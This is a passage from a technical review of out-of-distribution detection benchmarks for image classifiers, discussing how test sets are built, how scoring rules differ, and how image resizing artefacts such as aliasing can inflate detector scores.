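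Ahmed and Courville reply that applications do face close relatives of known classes, such as new species or new strains of a pathogen. Krumpl and colleagues show that one source can also offer more variety. They used the same camera in a sorting machine to photograph 444 kinds of small object, from varieties of wheat to stones and glass. Bitterwolf and colleagues accept, however, that there is no way to sample randomly from all the concepts a system might encounter, and they recommend reporting each OOD class separately. On NINCO, their best detector wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which an average across classes would hide.

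A second difficulty is deciding what each image shows. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for new objects among 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier team had not assigned to any class. Their annotators had reverse image search and descriptions from GPT-5.4, and a third person joined them in disputed cases. They judged 655 images to be OOD and 962 to be ID, and could not settle the other 980. They also found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of the 474 images that the earlier team had explicitly marked as showing no ImageNet class.

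These images were unusually hard, though. In the random samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, at most 6.7% of images were unclear, and in most sets far more images contained familiar objects. Human judgement therefore seems to remove much more error than it adds. However, test sets without unclear images cannot show how detectors handle borderline cases.

The objection about shared biases is harder to answer. Ahmed and Courville noticed that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hands and race cars on a track, so a detector could flag the held-out class by its setting. They recommend holding out each class in turn, so that no single bias decides the result. This does not help with a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

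Combining sources, as NINCO does, adds variety, but Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that it may also reintroduce differences in appearance that a detector can exploit. Their own 655 images come from inside ImageNet, and no combination of classifier and detector they tested got FPR95 below 51%. For classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the set was 3.8 times as hard as NINCO by this measure. The lack of differences between sources may explain some of the gap, but the images were also bound to be difficult because ImageNet's original annotators had mistaken them for familiar classes.

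How much a shared source matters depends on the application. Krumpl and colleagues' camera setup is almost identical to that of working sorting machines, so a detector in a factory would receive images of new objects in much the same form as in the test. A phone application will receive images of new objects from new cameras, and a test that changes only the content cannot measure how well its detector would handle both changes together.

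## The case for counting differences in image quality as part of the shift

A deployed model has to handle changes in cameras, scanners and compression settings. A hospital may train a classifier on images from one scanner and later buy another that shows the same organs with different contrast and noise. If a tester removes such differences before testing, the measured shift will be smaller than the one the hospital faces. Some researchers therefore count differences in image quality as part of the shift, though they disagree on how a detector should respond to them.

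### How a change in appearance causes harm

Classifiers often fail on familiar objects when only the appearance changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes, accuracy over the whole set fell to 54.4%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar drop for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, from 70.1% on ImageNet to 44.4% on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, compression and other damage.

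These failures weaken Ahmed and Courville's argument that a recogniser should be robust to a change of camera because the object is the same. Accepting the new images is harmless only if the recogniser still identifies the object. A more robust recogniser would solve the problem, but medical training data are often scarce or inaccessible for privacy reasons, as Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark for medical images. A hospital that lacks such data may gain more from a detector that flags images from a new scanner than from trying to make its classifier work on all of them.

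### Two ways to score a blurred photograph

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should reject every image that the network labels wrongly and keep the rest, whatever the cause of the shift. An image of a new class should always be rejected, because none of the network's labels can be right for it.

Full-spectrum detection, OpenOOD's broader setting, counts every image of a known class as ID, so the detector should accept the image whatever label the network gives it. The table applies both rules to a blurred photograph of a dog, where "dog" is one of the network's classes.

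| Network's label | Detector's decision | Human-centric rule | Full-spectrum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Accept | Correct | Correct |
| Dog | Reject | Error | Error |
| Cat | Accept | Error | Correct |
| Cat | Reject | Correct | Error |

The rules give different results only when the network mislabels the photograph. In the full-spectrum setting, the wrong label still lowers the classifier's accuracy, which OpenOOD reports separately.

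The choice of rule can change the result even when the detector's scores stay the same. The five ID and five OOD scores in the earlier example gave an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose the test also includes two blurred dogs, with scores of 0.35 and 0.60. If the tester counts them as ID, the OOD image scores higher in 24 of 35 pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.69. If the tester treats blur as a shift to be detected and counts them as OOD, the OOD image scores higher in 29 of 35 pairs, and the AUROC rises to 0.83.

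Zhu and colleagues use a detection error rate instead:

error rate = (correctly labelled images rejected + wrongly labelled images accepted) / all images

They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% or 99% of the training images that the network labels correctly. In the example, if the threshold is 0.42 and the network labels all five ordinary ID images correctly, the detector wrongly rejects one of them and wrongly accepts three OOD images. If the network recognises only the dog at 0.35, the detector handles both dogs correctly, and the error rate is 4/12, or 33%. If the network recognises only the dog at 0.60, the detector gets both wrong, and the error rate is 6/12, or 50%.

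### Detectors judged by the network's mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers. Their eight test sets were the ImageNet validation images, four sets of new classes and three sets of familiar classes with a changed appearance: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs.

Whether misclassified images count as ID can by itself reverse the ranking of two detectors. With ResNet-50 on the four new-class sets, the top-probability detector's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, when all validation images counted as ID. It was 16.6 points better when only correctly classified images did. Misclassified images often have a low top probability, so the detector flags them, and the usual test counts this as an error.

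The table shows some of their error rates for ResNet-50, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled training images. ReAct limits unusually strong signals inside the network, and ViM combines the network's features with its class scores. On iNaturalist, which contains only new classes, the error rate is the share of images accepted.

| Detector | iNaturalist | ImageNet-C | Average of eight sets |
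|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 10.5% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| ReAct | 5.5% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| ViM | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| GradNorm | 20.4% | 45.3% | 37.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.8% | 45.8% | 62.1% |

ReAct rejects more of the new classes, but the top-probability detector makes fewer errors on damaged photographs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no detector consistently beats the top-probability detector by a clear margin, and that researchers may have overestimated the field's progress. Some detectors beat it clearly on particular networks. At the 99% threshold, Mahalanobis has an average error rate of 25.0% on NASNetLarge, against 33.8% for top probability. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis does worse, with 68.1% against 31.6%.

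The error rate helps someone decide whether to trust a prediction, but it is less useful as a measure of shift because it depends on how well the classifier handles the changed images. If a classifier labels every heavily compressed image correctly, the detector should reject none of them, however different they look. A weaker classifier might mislabel half of the same images, and the detector should then reject that half.

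### Detectors in the full-spectrum setting

For their full-spectrum test on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C to the ID side and left the OOD sets unchanged. They drew the ImageNet-C images evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near-OOD sets. The table gives three examples, including SHE, which compares an image's features with a typical pattern for each class.

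| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MOS, which groups the classes during training, had the smallest drop on the near-OOD sets, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result was 69.7%, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which adds distorted copies of the training images.

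The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* helps explain these drops. It tests how well detectors distinguish each of the same three sets from ordinary ImageNet images. The top-probability detector reaches an AUROC of 80.5% on ImageNet-R and 77.1% on ImageNet-C, against 80.0% on the new classes in NINCO. By this score, familiar objects in an unfamiliar style are about as easy to distinguish from ordinary ImageNet images as new objects are. The detector reaches only 58.5% on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are much closer to the originals.

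Zhang and colleagues consider this sensitivity a fault. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call an oddly styled dog unknown, and a system that rejects it may discard a correct prediction. But the classifier's accuracy also falls to 54.4% on these images. Some of the rejections that lower the full-spectrum AUROC are therefore probably useful warnings, and they would count in the detector's favour under the human-centric rule.

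### Grading shift by degree

Both rules still require the tester to decide whether an image shows a known class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares this decision to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Its benchmark instead grades ImageNet-21K images by how much their content and appearance differ from ImageNet's.

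The grading starts from CLIP's features, a list of numbers that describes an image or a text. A matrix W rotates this list, and the researchers assign the first half of the result to content and the second half to appearance. They train W on text alone, because it is easy to change one aspect of a sentence at a time. Starting from "a photo of a dog", for example, one variant could change the object to a truck and another could change the photo to a sketch. Training pushes W towards a rotation in which the content half satisfies

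distance(original, new style) + α ≤ distance(original, new object)

where α is a fixed margin. The appearance half has to satisfy the reverse. Because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, the same W can then split the features of images.

An image's content shift is the distance from its content half to that of the tenth-nearest image in ImageNet. The researchers use the tenth-nearest because the nearest may be a fluke. They measure appearance shift the same way with the other half, then divide each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 groups.

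The split works fairly well. With the content half alone, CLIP labels 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the full features. The appearance half gets 7.3%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so it still holds some information about content.

The two scales are also hard to separate in real photographs. Of the 43,793 images at the highest level of appearance shift, 38,703 are at the highest level of content shift too, and some of the 64 groups are almost empty. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make a second collection, with 5,000 images per group in 51 styles, such as watercolour and papercut.

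They tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50, using one group at a time as the OOD data. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, with each additional level for five of the detectors. KNN measures an image's distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space.

| Detector | Real: content | Real: appearance | Generated: content | Generated: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
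| Top probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On real photographs, most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the lowest and highest levels of content shift, while changes in appearance made detection slightly harder. On the generated images, stronger changes in appearance made detection easier for five of the eight detectors. The researchers suggest that a modest change in appearance obscures the content, but a drastic one, such as a papercut style, is enough on its own for a detector to flag the image.

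### Scanners, smoke and new content in OpenMIBOOD

OpenMIBOOD covers three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue, identifying surgical instruments and telling healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease. Gutbrod and colleagues object to merging ordinary and covariate-shifted images, as full-spectrum detection does. They measure how well a detector distinguishes the two, so under their scoring a detector should flag a scan from a new machine even if the classifier labels it correctly.

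| ID images | Change in appearance only | Similar images with new content | Unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue from one scanner | The same cancer type from two other scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cell samples from other medical tests |
| Gallbladder surgery without smoke | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| T1-weighted brain MRI | T2-weighted MRI, or T1-weighted MRI from another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

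This division involves judgement, as the placement of the CT scans shows. They come from the same study participants as the MRI scans and have the same diagnoses, so by the usual definition only their appearance differs. But Gutbrod and colleagues group them with images that have new content, because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to be reliable on CT.

They also prepare the images so that each group contains mainly the intended change. They cut the tissue images into 50×50-pixel patches around individual cells. They leave out two surgical videos from other hospitals, and in two outside surgical collections they crop the black border that many endoscopes leave around the picture. They resample the MRI scans of two brain collections to the same spacing, remove the skull and rotate the scans from one machine to match the others. They normalise the tissue and surgical images with fixed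 means and standard deviations for each colour, and z-normalise the brain scans.

The tissue images show most clearly what a detector responds to. MDSEns, which had the best overall results, extends Mahalanobis by measuring distances at several depths in the network.

| Change from the ID tissue images | MDSEns | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner only, first case | 98.6% | 51.7% |
| Scanner only, second case | 99.8% | 55.0% |
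| Cancer type, same scanner and laboratory | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| Another cancer type, same scanner and laboratory | 73.8% | 53.7% |
| Cancer type, species, scanner and laboratory | 99.0% | 54.1% |

MDSEns separates the images almost perfectly whenever the scanner changes, but much less well when only the cancer type does. Much of its 91.8% average over all seven groups with new cancers therefore comes from detecting scanner differences. Without the separate scanner-only groups, a reader could easily take that figure as evidence that MDSEns detects unfamiliar disease. MDSEns also benefits from weighting its measurements using validation images that include OOD examples.

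The top-probability detector has the opposite weakness. Its AUROC is 19.4% on T2-weighted brain scans, so the classifier is usually more confident on these scans than on the kind it was trained on. On medium smoke the AUROC is 23.8%. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the classifier bases its predictions on the instrument, and the smoke is often elsewhere in the image. They define medium smoke as smoke that leaves the instrument clearly distinguishable, so a surgeon may not need a warning about it.

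These results don't show how much a new scanner harms classification, because the benchmark reports classification performance only on ID images. If the classifier works equally well on images from the second scanner, MDSEns would cause many false alarms. If the classifier fails on them, the top-probability detector would miss most of the failures.

### Differences that only the benchmark contains

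Even if image quality belongs to the shift, some measured differences do not. Suppose a detector responds only to the resizing noise in ODIN's shrunken LSUN files and gets an AUROC of 100% on them. Its AUROC would be 50% in an application that smooths photographs before shrinking them, because no image would contain the noise, and also in one that uses the same faulty resizing code, because every image would. The detector would be useful only if unfamiliar images were more likely than familiar ones to have gone through that code.

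Neither scoring rule reliably shows whether a detector is rejecting images because of resizing artefacts. The human-centric rule counts every rejection of a new object as correct, whatever caused it. Full-spectrum detection exposes the mistake only if some of the altered ID images contain the same artefact.

A useful check is whether the difference would occur in use, and whether it would then affect familiar images too.

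| Difference | Source | In use |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Hospital | Affects familiar and new conditions alike |
| Smoke | Surgery | Affects familiar and new instruments alike |
| Black border | Endoscope | Real, but OpenMIBOOD removes it from two collections |
| Noise in the shrunken LSUN files | Benchmark's resizing code | Absent, unless the application uses similar code |
| Traces of an image generator | Benchmark's production method | Absent, unless users submit generated images |

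Traces of the generator seem to have affected the graded benchmark. At low levels of content shift, most detectors did better on generated images than on real ones, and the researchers suspect that the generator leaves patterns a network can pick up. GradNorm did much worse, which they attribute to prompts that name only one object and so produce simpler pictures.

An artificial change can still represent a real one. ImageNet-C also uses software to damage images, but the photographs are familiar and the damage is of kinds that cameras and compression cause. A tester can therefore compare each damaged image with its original and measure the effect of the damage alone. The shrunken LSUN files have no matching originals among the ID images.

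Real medical data can contain both kinds of difference. The publishers of the brain tumour scans in OpenMIBOOD had already resampled them and removed the skull, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues themselves processed the ID scans, which come from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. MDSEns separates the tumour scans from the ID scans with an AUROC of 99.98%. The tumours, the scanners and the two preparation routines could all contribute to that result, but only the first two would be part of the shift in a hospital that processed every scan the same way.

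## How resizing leaves traces that simple statistics can detect

Shrinking, enlarging or cropping an image changes how much its neighbouring pixels differ, so a detector can react to how the image was prepared. In several of ODIN's test sets, simple arithmetic on pixel values can distinguish the images from CIFAR-10 images without a trained classifier.

### Shrinking from 256 to 32 pixels a side

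When a 256×256 photograph is reduced to 32×32, each new pixel replaces an 8×8 block, and interpolation rules differ in how many of the original pixels they use to compute it. The table gives that number and the percentage of fine random noise that remains, measured by its standard deviation. The percentages are calculated from each rule's weights, assuming the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in neighbouring pixels.

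| Rule | Old pixels read for each new one | Noise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% |
| Plain bilinear | 4 | 50% |
| Plain bicubic | 16 | 64% |
| Block average | 64 | 12.5% |
| Smoothed bilinear | 256 | 8% |
| Smoothed bicubic | 1,024 | 10% |

The difference between "plain" and "smoothed" lies in how the rule measures distance. Bilinear interpolation gives an old pixel at distance s from the centre of the new one the weight

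u(s) = max(1 − |s|, 0)

and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The plain version measures s in old pixels. At a factor of eight, the new centre falls midway between two old pixels, which each get a weight of 1/2, and all others are too far away to count. In two dimensions, that makes 2 × 2 = 4 pixels. The smoothed (anti-aliased) version divides the distances by eight, which stretches the filter over 16 old pixels in each direction. It therefore reads the whole block and part of the blocks around it.

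The result also depends on the shrinking factor. At a factor of two, plain bilinear averages the whole 2×2 block. At any odd factor, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on the centre of an old one. The formulas in Parmar show that plain bilinear and plain bicubic then give that old pixel all the weight, so both produce the same result as nearest-neighbour. For example, shrinking PyTorch-OOD's 224×224 noise images sevenfold with plain bilinear would copy only one pixel in 49.

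If the images in ODIN's TinyImageNet files measured 64×64 before shrinking, the artificial noise that *CSI* reports in them fits nearest-neighbour better than plain bilinear, which would have averaged each block and left little noise. For LSUN, too, *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* found nearest-neighbour the closest match. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, blame linear interpolation instead and list the ODIN paper among those that used it. They found that it caused severe aliasing and made OOD images easy to detect, so they switched to Lanczos, a wider filter. The two explanations are hard to tell apart for LSUN, because plain bilinear ignores 60 of every 64 pixels.

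### How false patterns arise

When a row of pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (255) is shrunk to half its length, nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each pair, so the new row is either all 0 or all 255. Averaging each pair instead gives a uniform grey of 127.5.

If every third pixel in a row is white (0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 255 and so on), the stripes are too fine for a row of half the length, and the ideal result is an even grey of 85. To halve a row, the smoothed bilinear filter uses the weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

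| Rule | First six pixels of the new row |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, 0 |
| Average of each pair | 0, 127.5, 127.5, 0, 127.5, 127.5 |
| Smoothed bilinear | 63.8, 95.6, 95.6, 63.8, 95.6, 95.6 |

Nearest-neighbour resizing produces false stripes at full contrast, twice as far apart relative to the scene as the real ones. Averaging halves their contrast, and the smoothed filter reduces it to an eighth.

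Parmar shows the same effect in two dimensions by shrinking a pattern of concentric rings from 200 to 40 pixels a side. Plain subsampling produced a grid of extra circles. The smoothed filters kept the wide rings in the middle and turned the fine outer ones grey, though block averaging left some false circles. In photographs of faces, filters without smoothing made hair and glasses noisier. When software skips most of the pixels, an attacker can hide a second picture in the few it reads, and that picture appears after shrinking.

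### One filter name, several results

The same filter name can produce different images because not all libraries stretch the filter. Pillow does so automatically, but the OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch functions that Parmar tested did not by default. When a "bilinear" resize shrinks an image from 256 to 32 pixels per side, Pillow therefore computes each new pixel from 256 old ones, while the others use four.

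Parmar measured the consequences with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common way to compare real images with those from a generator. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets have an FID of 0. The researchers shrank portraits from 1024 to 299 pixels a side and did the same with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator.

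| Rule | Same portraits, compared with Pillow bicubic | Generated faces, compared with portraits in Pillow bicubic | Generated faces and portraits, both with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column compares the portraits with themselves, so the whole distance comes from resizing. Using PyTorch's bilinear filter instead of Pillow's bicubic moved the portraits further (4.36) than replacing them with generated faces did (2.98). Competing generators typically differ by less than 1 on these portraits.

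Mismatched resizing therefore makes two sets look further apart. But when both sets went through the same unsmoothed filter, the distance fell slightly below 2.98. The researchers explain that smoothing preserves more of the original information, which makes the FID more sensitive to real differences. Resizing both sets poorly in the same way can thus hide part of a shift. Because the FID is not an OOD detector, these figures do not show how many points of AUROC a mismatch would add.

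Compression has a similar effect. At 256×256 pixels, saving the portraits as JPEG files at quality 75 produced an FID of 21 between the compressed and uncompressed versions, though the two looked almost the same. LSUN's photographs were also saved at this quality, and Parmar trained a generator on the dataset's pictures of churches. The generator's FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48 when the researchers compressed its images at quality 87. The generated images had gained some of the compression marks in the real photographs without becoming more realistic in any useful sense.

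Some defaults have changed since these tests. According to PyTorch, the resize function in older versions of torchvision always smoothed Pillow images but smoothed tensors, the arrays that networks take as input, only if the user asked for it. A later version of the documentation, PyTorch's *Resize*, warned that this difference could significantly affect a network's performance and recommended using the same input type when training the network and when using it. PyTorch then announced that smoothing would become the default for both types from version 0.17. Release notes reproduced by Safety CLI confirm the change for bilinear and bicubic resizing.

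The same line of torchvision code can therefore produce different test images before and after the update if it receives tensors. Nearest-neighbour resizing still does no smoothing. The new default applies to torchvision's transforms, not to the separate PyTorch function that Parmar tested, so PyTorch programs can still differ in how they resize images.

### The blur of enlargement

Enlarging an image leaves the opposite trace. The software has to invent pixels between the old ones, and linear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of its neighbours. If a new pixel lies midway between two independent neighbours a and b, each with variance σ², its variance is

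Var((a + b)/2) = (σ² + σ²)/4 = σ²/2

or half that of its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, so the loss is smaller there. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the variance falls by only 5%.

The differences between neighbouring pixels shrink much more. Adding midpoints to the row 10, 50, 20 gives 10, 30, 50, 35, 20. The steps of 40 and 30 become two steps of 20 and two of 15, so the average squared step falls from 1,250 to 312.5, a quarter of its former value.

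The traces of resizing matter when a tester uses small images as OOD data for a network trained on ImageNet. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels a side with bilinear interpolation spreads each difference between neighbouring pixels over seven pixels, which cuts the average squared difference along a row to about 1/49 of its original value. Nearest-neighbour enlargement avoids this blur but produces 7×7 blocks of identical pixels. Most ImageNet photographs are shrunk before they enter the same network, so either trace could reveal which dataset an image came from.

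### Cropping without interpolation

A crop copies pixels unchanged, so it adds neither aliasing nor blur, but it shows the scene at a different scale from a shrunken image. Suppose a photograph 256 pixels wide shows a wall that brightens evenly from 0 at the left edge to 255 at the right. In a 32×32 crop, horizontally adjacent pixels differ by 1. If the tester shrinks the whole photograph to 32×32 instead, they differ by 8, even with perfect smoothing. The squared difference is then 64 times as large, although both images show the same wall.

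A crop can look smoother or rougher than a shrunken copy, depending on the picture. With fine texture such as carpet, the crop can look rougher because it keeps every fibre, while a smoothed resize averages the fibres away.

Ahmed and Courville looked through ODIN's cropped LSUN set and found that most patches have a uniform colour and texture, with little structure. Measuring only the strength of the edges in each image separated these patches from CIFAR-10 with an average precision of about 87.5%.

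### A model of single pixel values

Ahmed and Courville also tried an even simpler model on five of ODIN's sets. For each colour channel, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians, or bell curves, to the pixel values of CIFAR-10:

p(v) = w₁N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(v; μ₂, σ₂²) + w₃N(v; μ₃, σ₃²)

Here v is a pixel value, N is a bell curve with the given mean and variance, and the weights w add up to 1. An image is unusual if its pixel values have a low probability under this model. The model contains no information about objects or classes.

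| OOD set | Average precision |
|---|---|
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.77% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 99.21% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.03% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |

If each test used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, random scores would give 50%. The model is therefore nearly perfect on the shrunken sets and close to chance on the LSUN patches.

Ahmed and Courville attribute the failure to the low variance of the patches. Suppose ID values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD values have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.3. Under a bell curve fitted to the ID values, the log-probability of a value v is a constant minus v²/2. The subtracted term averages 0.5 for the ID values and only 0.045 for the OOD values. The OOD values therefore get a higher log-probability on average than the data the curve was fitted to, even though their narrow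 range makes them easy to recognise.

The high scores on the shrunken sets are consistent with aliasing. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps very dark and very bright pixels that averaging would pull towards the middle, and these extreme values have a low probability under the model. But a model that treats pixels one by one cannot detect the jagged patterns themselves, and other differences in brightness or colour could also lower the probability.

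The strongest reason for caution is cropped TinyImageNet, where the model reached 96.84% even though the images were not resized for ODIN. Something else must explain that score, perhaps the photographs themselves or the way they were first reduced to 64×64. Pixel values alone can therefore separate these sets from CIFAR-10, but the result doesn't show that ODIN's resizing is responsible. The model also scored near chance on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, which suggests that it relies on differences between sources.

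### Total variation and the repaired sets

*CSI* used a statistic that responds to jagged detail more directly. The total variation of an image x adds up the squared differences between all pairs of adjacent pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

A row of 10, 12, 11, 13 has a total variation of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, while 10, 40, 15, 50 has 900 + 625 + 1,225 = 2,750. The researchers then scored each image by its distance from the average of the M training images:

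score(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σ TV(xₘ)|

Because the score uses an absolute value, an image can score as unusual for being too rough or too smooth. The score needs only one number from the training data, the average total variation.

To test whether the artificial noise mattered, the researchers computed the score for the original resized sets and for their repaired versions, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX). CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set throughout. The torchvision function used to make the repaired sets was a wrapper around Pillow at the time, according to Parmar, so it used a smoothed filter.

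| OOD set | AUROC of the total-variation score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.70% |
| ImageNet, resized | 90.53% |
| SVHN | 85.88% |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 66.17% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.13% |

On the original LSUN set, this score beat an ordinary classifier's top probability, which reached 90.7% in the same paper. On the repaired sets, the score was near chance. Its 44.13% on LSUN (FIX) means these images were usually closer to the training set's average total variation than CIFAR-10's own test images were.

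Faulty resizing is the most likely explanation for the drop of more than 50 points on LSUN. Both versions show the same ten kinds of scene, so a change in content can hardly account for it. However, the two versions contain different photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interpolation.

The two ImageNet sets differ more. The original comes from TinyImageNet, whereas *CSI* uses 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. It leaves out airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. The classes and starting image size changed along with the resizing code, so the table cannot separate their effects.

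Unusual total variation, such as that behind SVHN's 85.88%, does not have to come from faulty resizing. SVHN's close-up pictures of house numbers contain large plain areas, which alone may make them unusually smooth.

The repaired sets may still contain processing traces even if they score near 50%. Total variation reduces an image to one number, and two sets can match on it while differing in colour or compression artefacts. LSUN (FIX), for instance, comes from JPEG photographs. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8×8 pixels, and a smoothed eightfold resize averages away much of the damage within each block, but some may remain.

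Later researchers nevertheless adopted the repaired LSUN set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) reported results on both versions and described the older one as containing artefacts.

Total variation easily separates the original sets, but trained detectors may not rely on it. In the *CSI* experiments, replacing the original LSUN set with the repaired one lowered the AUROC of an ordinary classifier's top probability only from 90.7% to 87.5%, but lowered that of a detector trained to recognise rotated images from 89.2% to 77.7%. The second detector may have depended more on the resizing noise, or the new photographs may have been harder for it to detect for other reasons. Distinguishing these explanations requires resizing the same photographs in different ways and checking whether the detector's scores change.

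## How far detector scores and rankings move when the resizing changes

To isolate the effect of resizing, a tester has to run the same detectors on the same photographs resized in several ways. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* did this with LSUN, and the best detector on one version was the worst on another.

### The same photographs under four interpolation rules

The researchers shrank the 10,000 LSUN test photographs with Pillow, using nearest-neighbour interpolation and three smoothed rules. They then ran four detectors on ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

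Top probability and Energy use only the network's class outputs. Gram records how strongly pairs of the network's internal features respond together on the training images, and flags images that fall outside the recorded range. AMP, the researchers' own method, gives the network both a random training image and the difference between that image and the test image. It repeats this with several training images and treats disagreement between the predictions as a sign that the test image is unfamiliar.

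Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

| ID set | Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Lanczos | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top probability | 41.5 / 94.0 | 47.8 / 91.6 | 45.3 / 92.4 | 45.5 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 / 98.4 | 34.5 / 92.9 | 32.0 / 93.8 | 33.0 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram | 1.8 / 99.2 | 46.2 / 90.7 | 46.3 / 91.3 | 49.0 / 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 / 98.4 | 13.0 / 97.4 | 14.3 / 97.2 | 13.9 / 97.2 |
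| CIFAR-100 | Top probability | 69.0 / 83.8 | 80.0 / 79.6 | 84.0 / 80.5 | 84.0 / 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 / 89.3 | 84.9 / 74.9 | 81.4 / 76.8 | 83.3 / 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram | 38.7 / 94.4 | 78.1 / 79.0 | 76.0 / 81.5 | 77.6 / 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 / 90.5 | 75.4 / 81.2 | 71.8 / 82.7 | 74.0 / 81.7 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Gram had the best AUROC under nearest-neighbour (99.2%) and the worst under bilinear (90.7%). Its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 46.2%, meaning it missed nearly half of the scenes under bilinear. Ranked by FPR95, Gram was third under bilinear, just ahead of top probability, and last under the other two smoothed resizing rules. AMP's AUROC fell only from 98.4% to 97.4%.

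AMP was less stable on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC fell 9.3 points with bilinear resizing. Gram fell 15.4 points and Energy 14.4, while top probability fell only 4.2. Energy went from 5.5 points ahead of top probability to 4.7 points behind it.

In these tests, nearly all of this movement comes from switching between nearest-neighbour and the smoothing filters. No detector's AUROC varies by more than 2.5 points among bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos.

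Averaging over versions of the test set hides the reversal. The researchers also report averages over six versions of LSUN, made up of these four and ODIN's shrunken and cropped files. On CIFAR-10, Gram's average AUROC is 94.9%, second to AMP, although Gram came last on every smoothed version.

Energy's AUROC of 98.4% in the table is doubtful. Energy accepts 28.6% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so it must put at least 28.6% × 5% = 1.4% of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, and its AUROC can't exceed 98.6%. The reported figure is almost at that limit and may be a misprint, perhaps for 94.8%. Gram's fall from first to last doesn't depend on this figure.

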